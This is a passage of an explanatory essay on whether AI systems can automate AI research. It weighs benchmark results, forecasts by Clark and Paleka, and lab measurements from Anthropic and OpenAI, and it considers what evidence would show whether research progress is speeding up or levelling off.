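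### Why Clark moved his forecast forward

In October, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 476* that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, whereas he had previously thought 2028 more likely. He cited recent AI breakthroughs in mathematics and rapid improvement on TasteVal, but gave no new percentages.

Both are evidence that AI can do more than routine coding, but neither comes close to showing that it can invent a new framework for AI research. TasteVal gave its models a problem and a score, and a program could check many of the proofs. This evidence therefore supports the change in Clark's forecast better if search is enough than if the field needs new concepts.

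Later tests show similar results. FrontierML gives agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power for each of 21 machine learning tasks. According to Clark's summary, a human researcher improved the average score by 56 points with $10 and by 66.1 with $200. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, improved it by 45.4 and 58.8 points, so it did slightly better with $200 than the human did with $10.

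Better agents also gained more from the extra money. Opus 5.5 improved by another 13.4 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best openly released model, improved by only 4.1. This fits the view that judgement multiplies the value of experiments. In 28% of the attempts, the agents trained a model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one, so they did more than adjust settings. But the human comparison seems to rest on one researcher, and every task came with a score.

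In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes a test of whether agents notice when their tools are wrong, which they will have to do to question a framework. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked agents to measure how a material conducts and stores heat. The agents designed their own heating experiments and had a simulator that sometimes left out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample. They had to give each answer as a range that reflected their uncertainty.

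When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their normal settings. They checked where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that. This is encouraging, since the agents in the shadow evaluations had relied too heavily on their own weak experiments. Still, finding a fault in a simulator of a standard laboratory problem is much easier than realising that a whole field has been using the wrong kind of network.

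### Could search create the taste it lacks?

Laboratories might be able to train taste directly. Paleka mentions, as a side point, reinforcement learning on the full research cycle, in which a model would propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, and become more likely to repeat the kinds of choices that led to good results. He calls conceptual advances in machine learning "the proper way" to build a superhuman researcher, but expects laboratories to use reinforcement learning instead. If this works, enough trial and error during training would produce a model that needs less trial and error when it does research.

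In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against itself, surprised experts with a move that became famous as Move 37. This is only a partial precedent for AI research, because a computer can play millions of games of Go, each with a clear result. Clark considers it a weakly discouraging sign that, ten years later, no more impressive machine insight has replaced Move 37 as the standard example.

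Paleka himself raises the main objection, which is that useful feedback on research ideas is sparse and comes long after the idea. How serious this is depends on the size of the test. A million small tests like those in the rescaling example take about as much computing power as one large run. If one idea in a thousand is a real improvement, those tests would produce a thousand successes, which might be enough to teach a model something about which small changes work.

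The model would also learn the weaknesses of those tests and avoid ideas that help only at a larger scale, like the method with the crossing curve. The laboratory could instead reward the trend across several sizes. Testing an idea at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest size takes as much computing power as 111 small tests, so the same total computing power would cover about 9,000 ideas and give only nine successes. Full-scale runs provide even less feedback, because a laboratory can do few of them and each combines many changes, which makes it hard to tell which idea helped.

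More chips can't entirely eliminate delay. If each result takes a month, a model can complete only twelve rounds of learning in a year, however many ideas it tests in each round.

Paleka's proposal therefore looks most promising for the kind of taste that TasteVal measures. To produce new frameworks, this taste would have to transfer from ideas that can be judged with small tests to ideas that can't. A researcher who helped create *TASTE* doubted that this transfer is easy. A laboratory could test for it by training a model on thousands of small research cycles, then giving it an open question from an unpublished paper and having experts grade the result.

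### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly routine projects.

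OpenAI uses milestones instead. It defines an "automated research intern" as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. Its next target, as Toner and colleagues note, is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The first milestone doesn't help distinguish the four cases, because people still define an intern's tasks and can supply any concepts it lacks. The second would be much more informative if OpenAI required the system to choose its own questions and succeed without human ideas.

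That month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI later estimated that its agents' success rate on short research tasks nearly tripled between March and October. That estimate is less favourable to his view, but it doesn't refute his wider doubt, because a laboratory can complete many more short tasks without its overall research speeding up by the same factor.

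The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released at the end of November says that AI systems in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of labour had not changed much. AISI considers it uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

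### What evidence would tell the cases apart?

At the CSET workshop, experts who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could often explain the same observation in ways that fit their own forecasts. For example, AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic may attribute this to a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist may blame poor software that developers will soon improve. Similarly, when AI automates a larger share of research tasks, the optimist expects this to speed up the rest. The sceptic thinks those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so progress on them only brings researchers closer to the next obstacle.

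Toner and colleagues still want much better data. They rank the skills that AI research requires from engineering at the lowest level, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy at the highest. When their report came out in January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. Tests such as TasteVal have since filled part of that gap, but they warn in the report that progress at the top levels may become visible only shortly before full automation.

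Laboratories could also publish data on their internal research. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power spent on AI-designed experiments with the amount spent on human-designed ones, which would show how much managers trust AI's taste. They also suggest counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve first authorship. That count would be especially useful if laboratories separated refinements from new frameworks, since an AI system could be first author of many small changes without supplying a new concept.

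Outsiders can't collect most of this information themselves. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation is unlikely to arrive as a single recognisable event and will happen almost entirely out of public view. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants companies to publish information about trends in automated AI research and wants Congress to require transparency about how they manage the risks. IFP also thinks the government needs more capacity to understand such information. Toner and colleagues caution that legal requirements might make companies that now share information informally more cautious.

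AISI is concerned that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do and assess the risks, so an early warning would be more useful than a record of how fast models have already improved. The average gain per experiment, measured against a fixed starting point, could provide one. If search is enough, this average should stay fairly steady as agents run more experiments. If the existing framework is running out of improvements to find, the average should start to fall while total progress is still speeding up, because the growing number of experiments makes up for the smaller gain from each.
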